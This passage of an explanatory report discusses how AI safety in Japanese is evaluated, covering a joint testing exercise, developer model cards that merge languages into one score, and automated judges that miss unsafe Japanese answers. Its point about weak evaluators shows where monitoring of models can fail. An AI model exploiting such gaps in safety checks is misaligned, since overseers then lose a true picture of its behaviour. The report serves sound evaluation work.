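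The project's Japanese tests ended in February 2025, and both models are now well behind the best available ones. A joint exercise in July 2025, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), also included Japanese and Mandarin, but it tested AI agents that use tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later joint exercise.

For newer models, the available figures come mainly from developers, whose summaries tend to combine languages. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model's multilingual safety score changed by less than 0.2 percentage points from the previous version. This single figure covers all the languages tested and gives a change instead of a refusal rate, so a large weakness in Japanese could go unnoticed if the earlier model had it too. Google's figures also come from automated evaluations. If its evaluator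 made the same errors as the judge in the joint exercise, it would miss many of the unsafe answers in Japanese. Anthropic also gives only an overall result for Claude Opus 5, which it describes as maintaining high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests while rarely refusing harmless ones.
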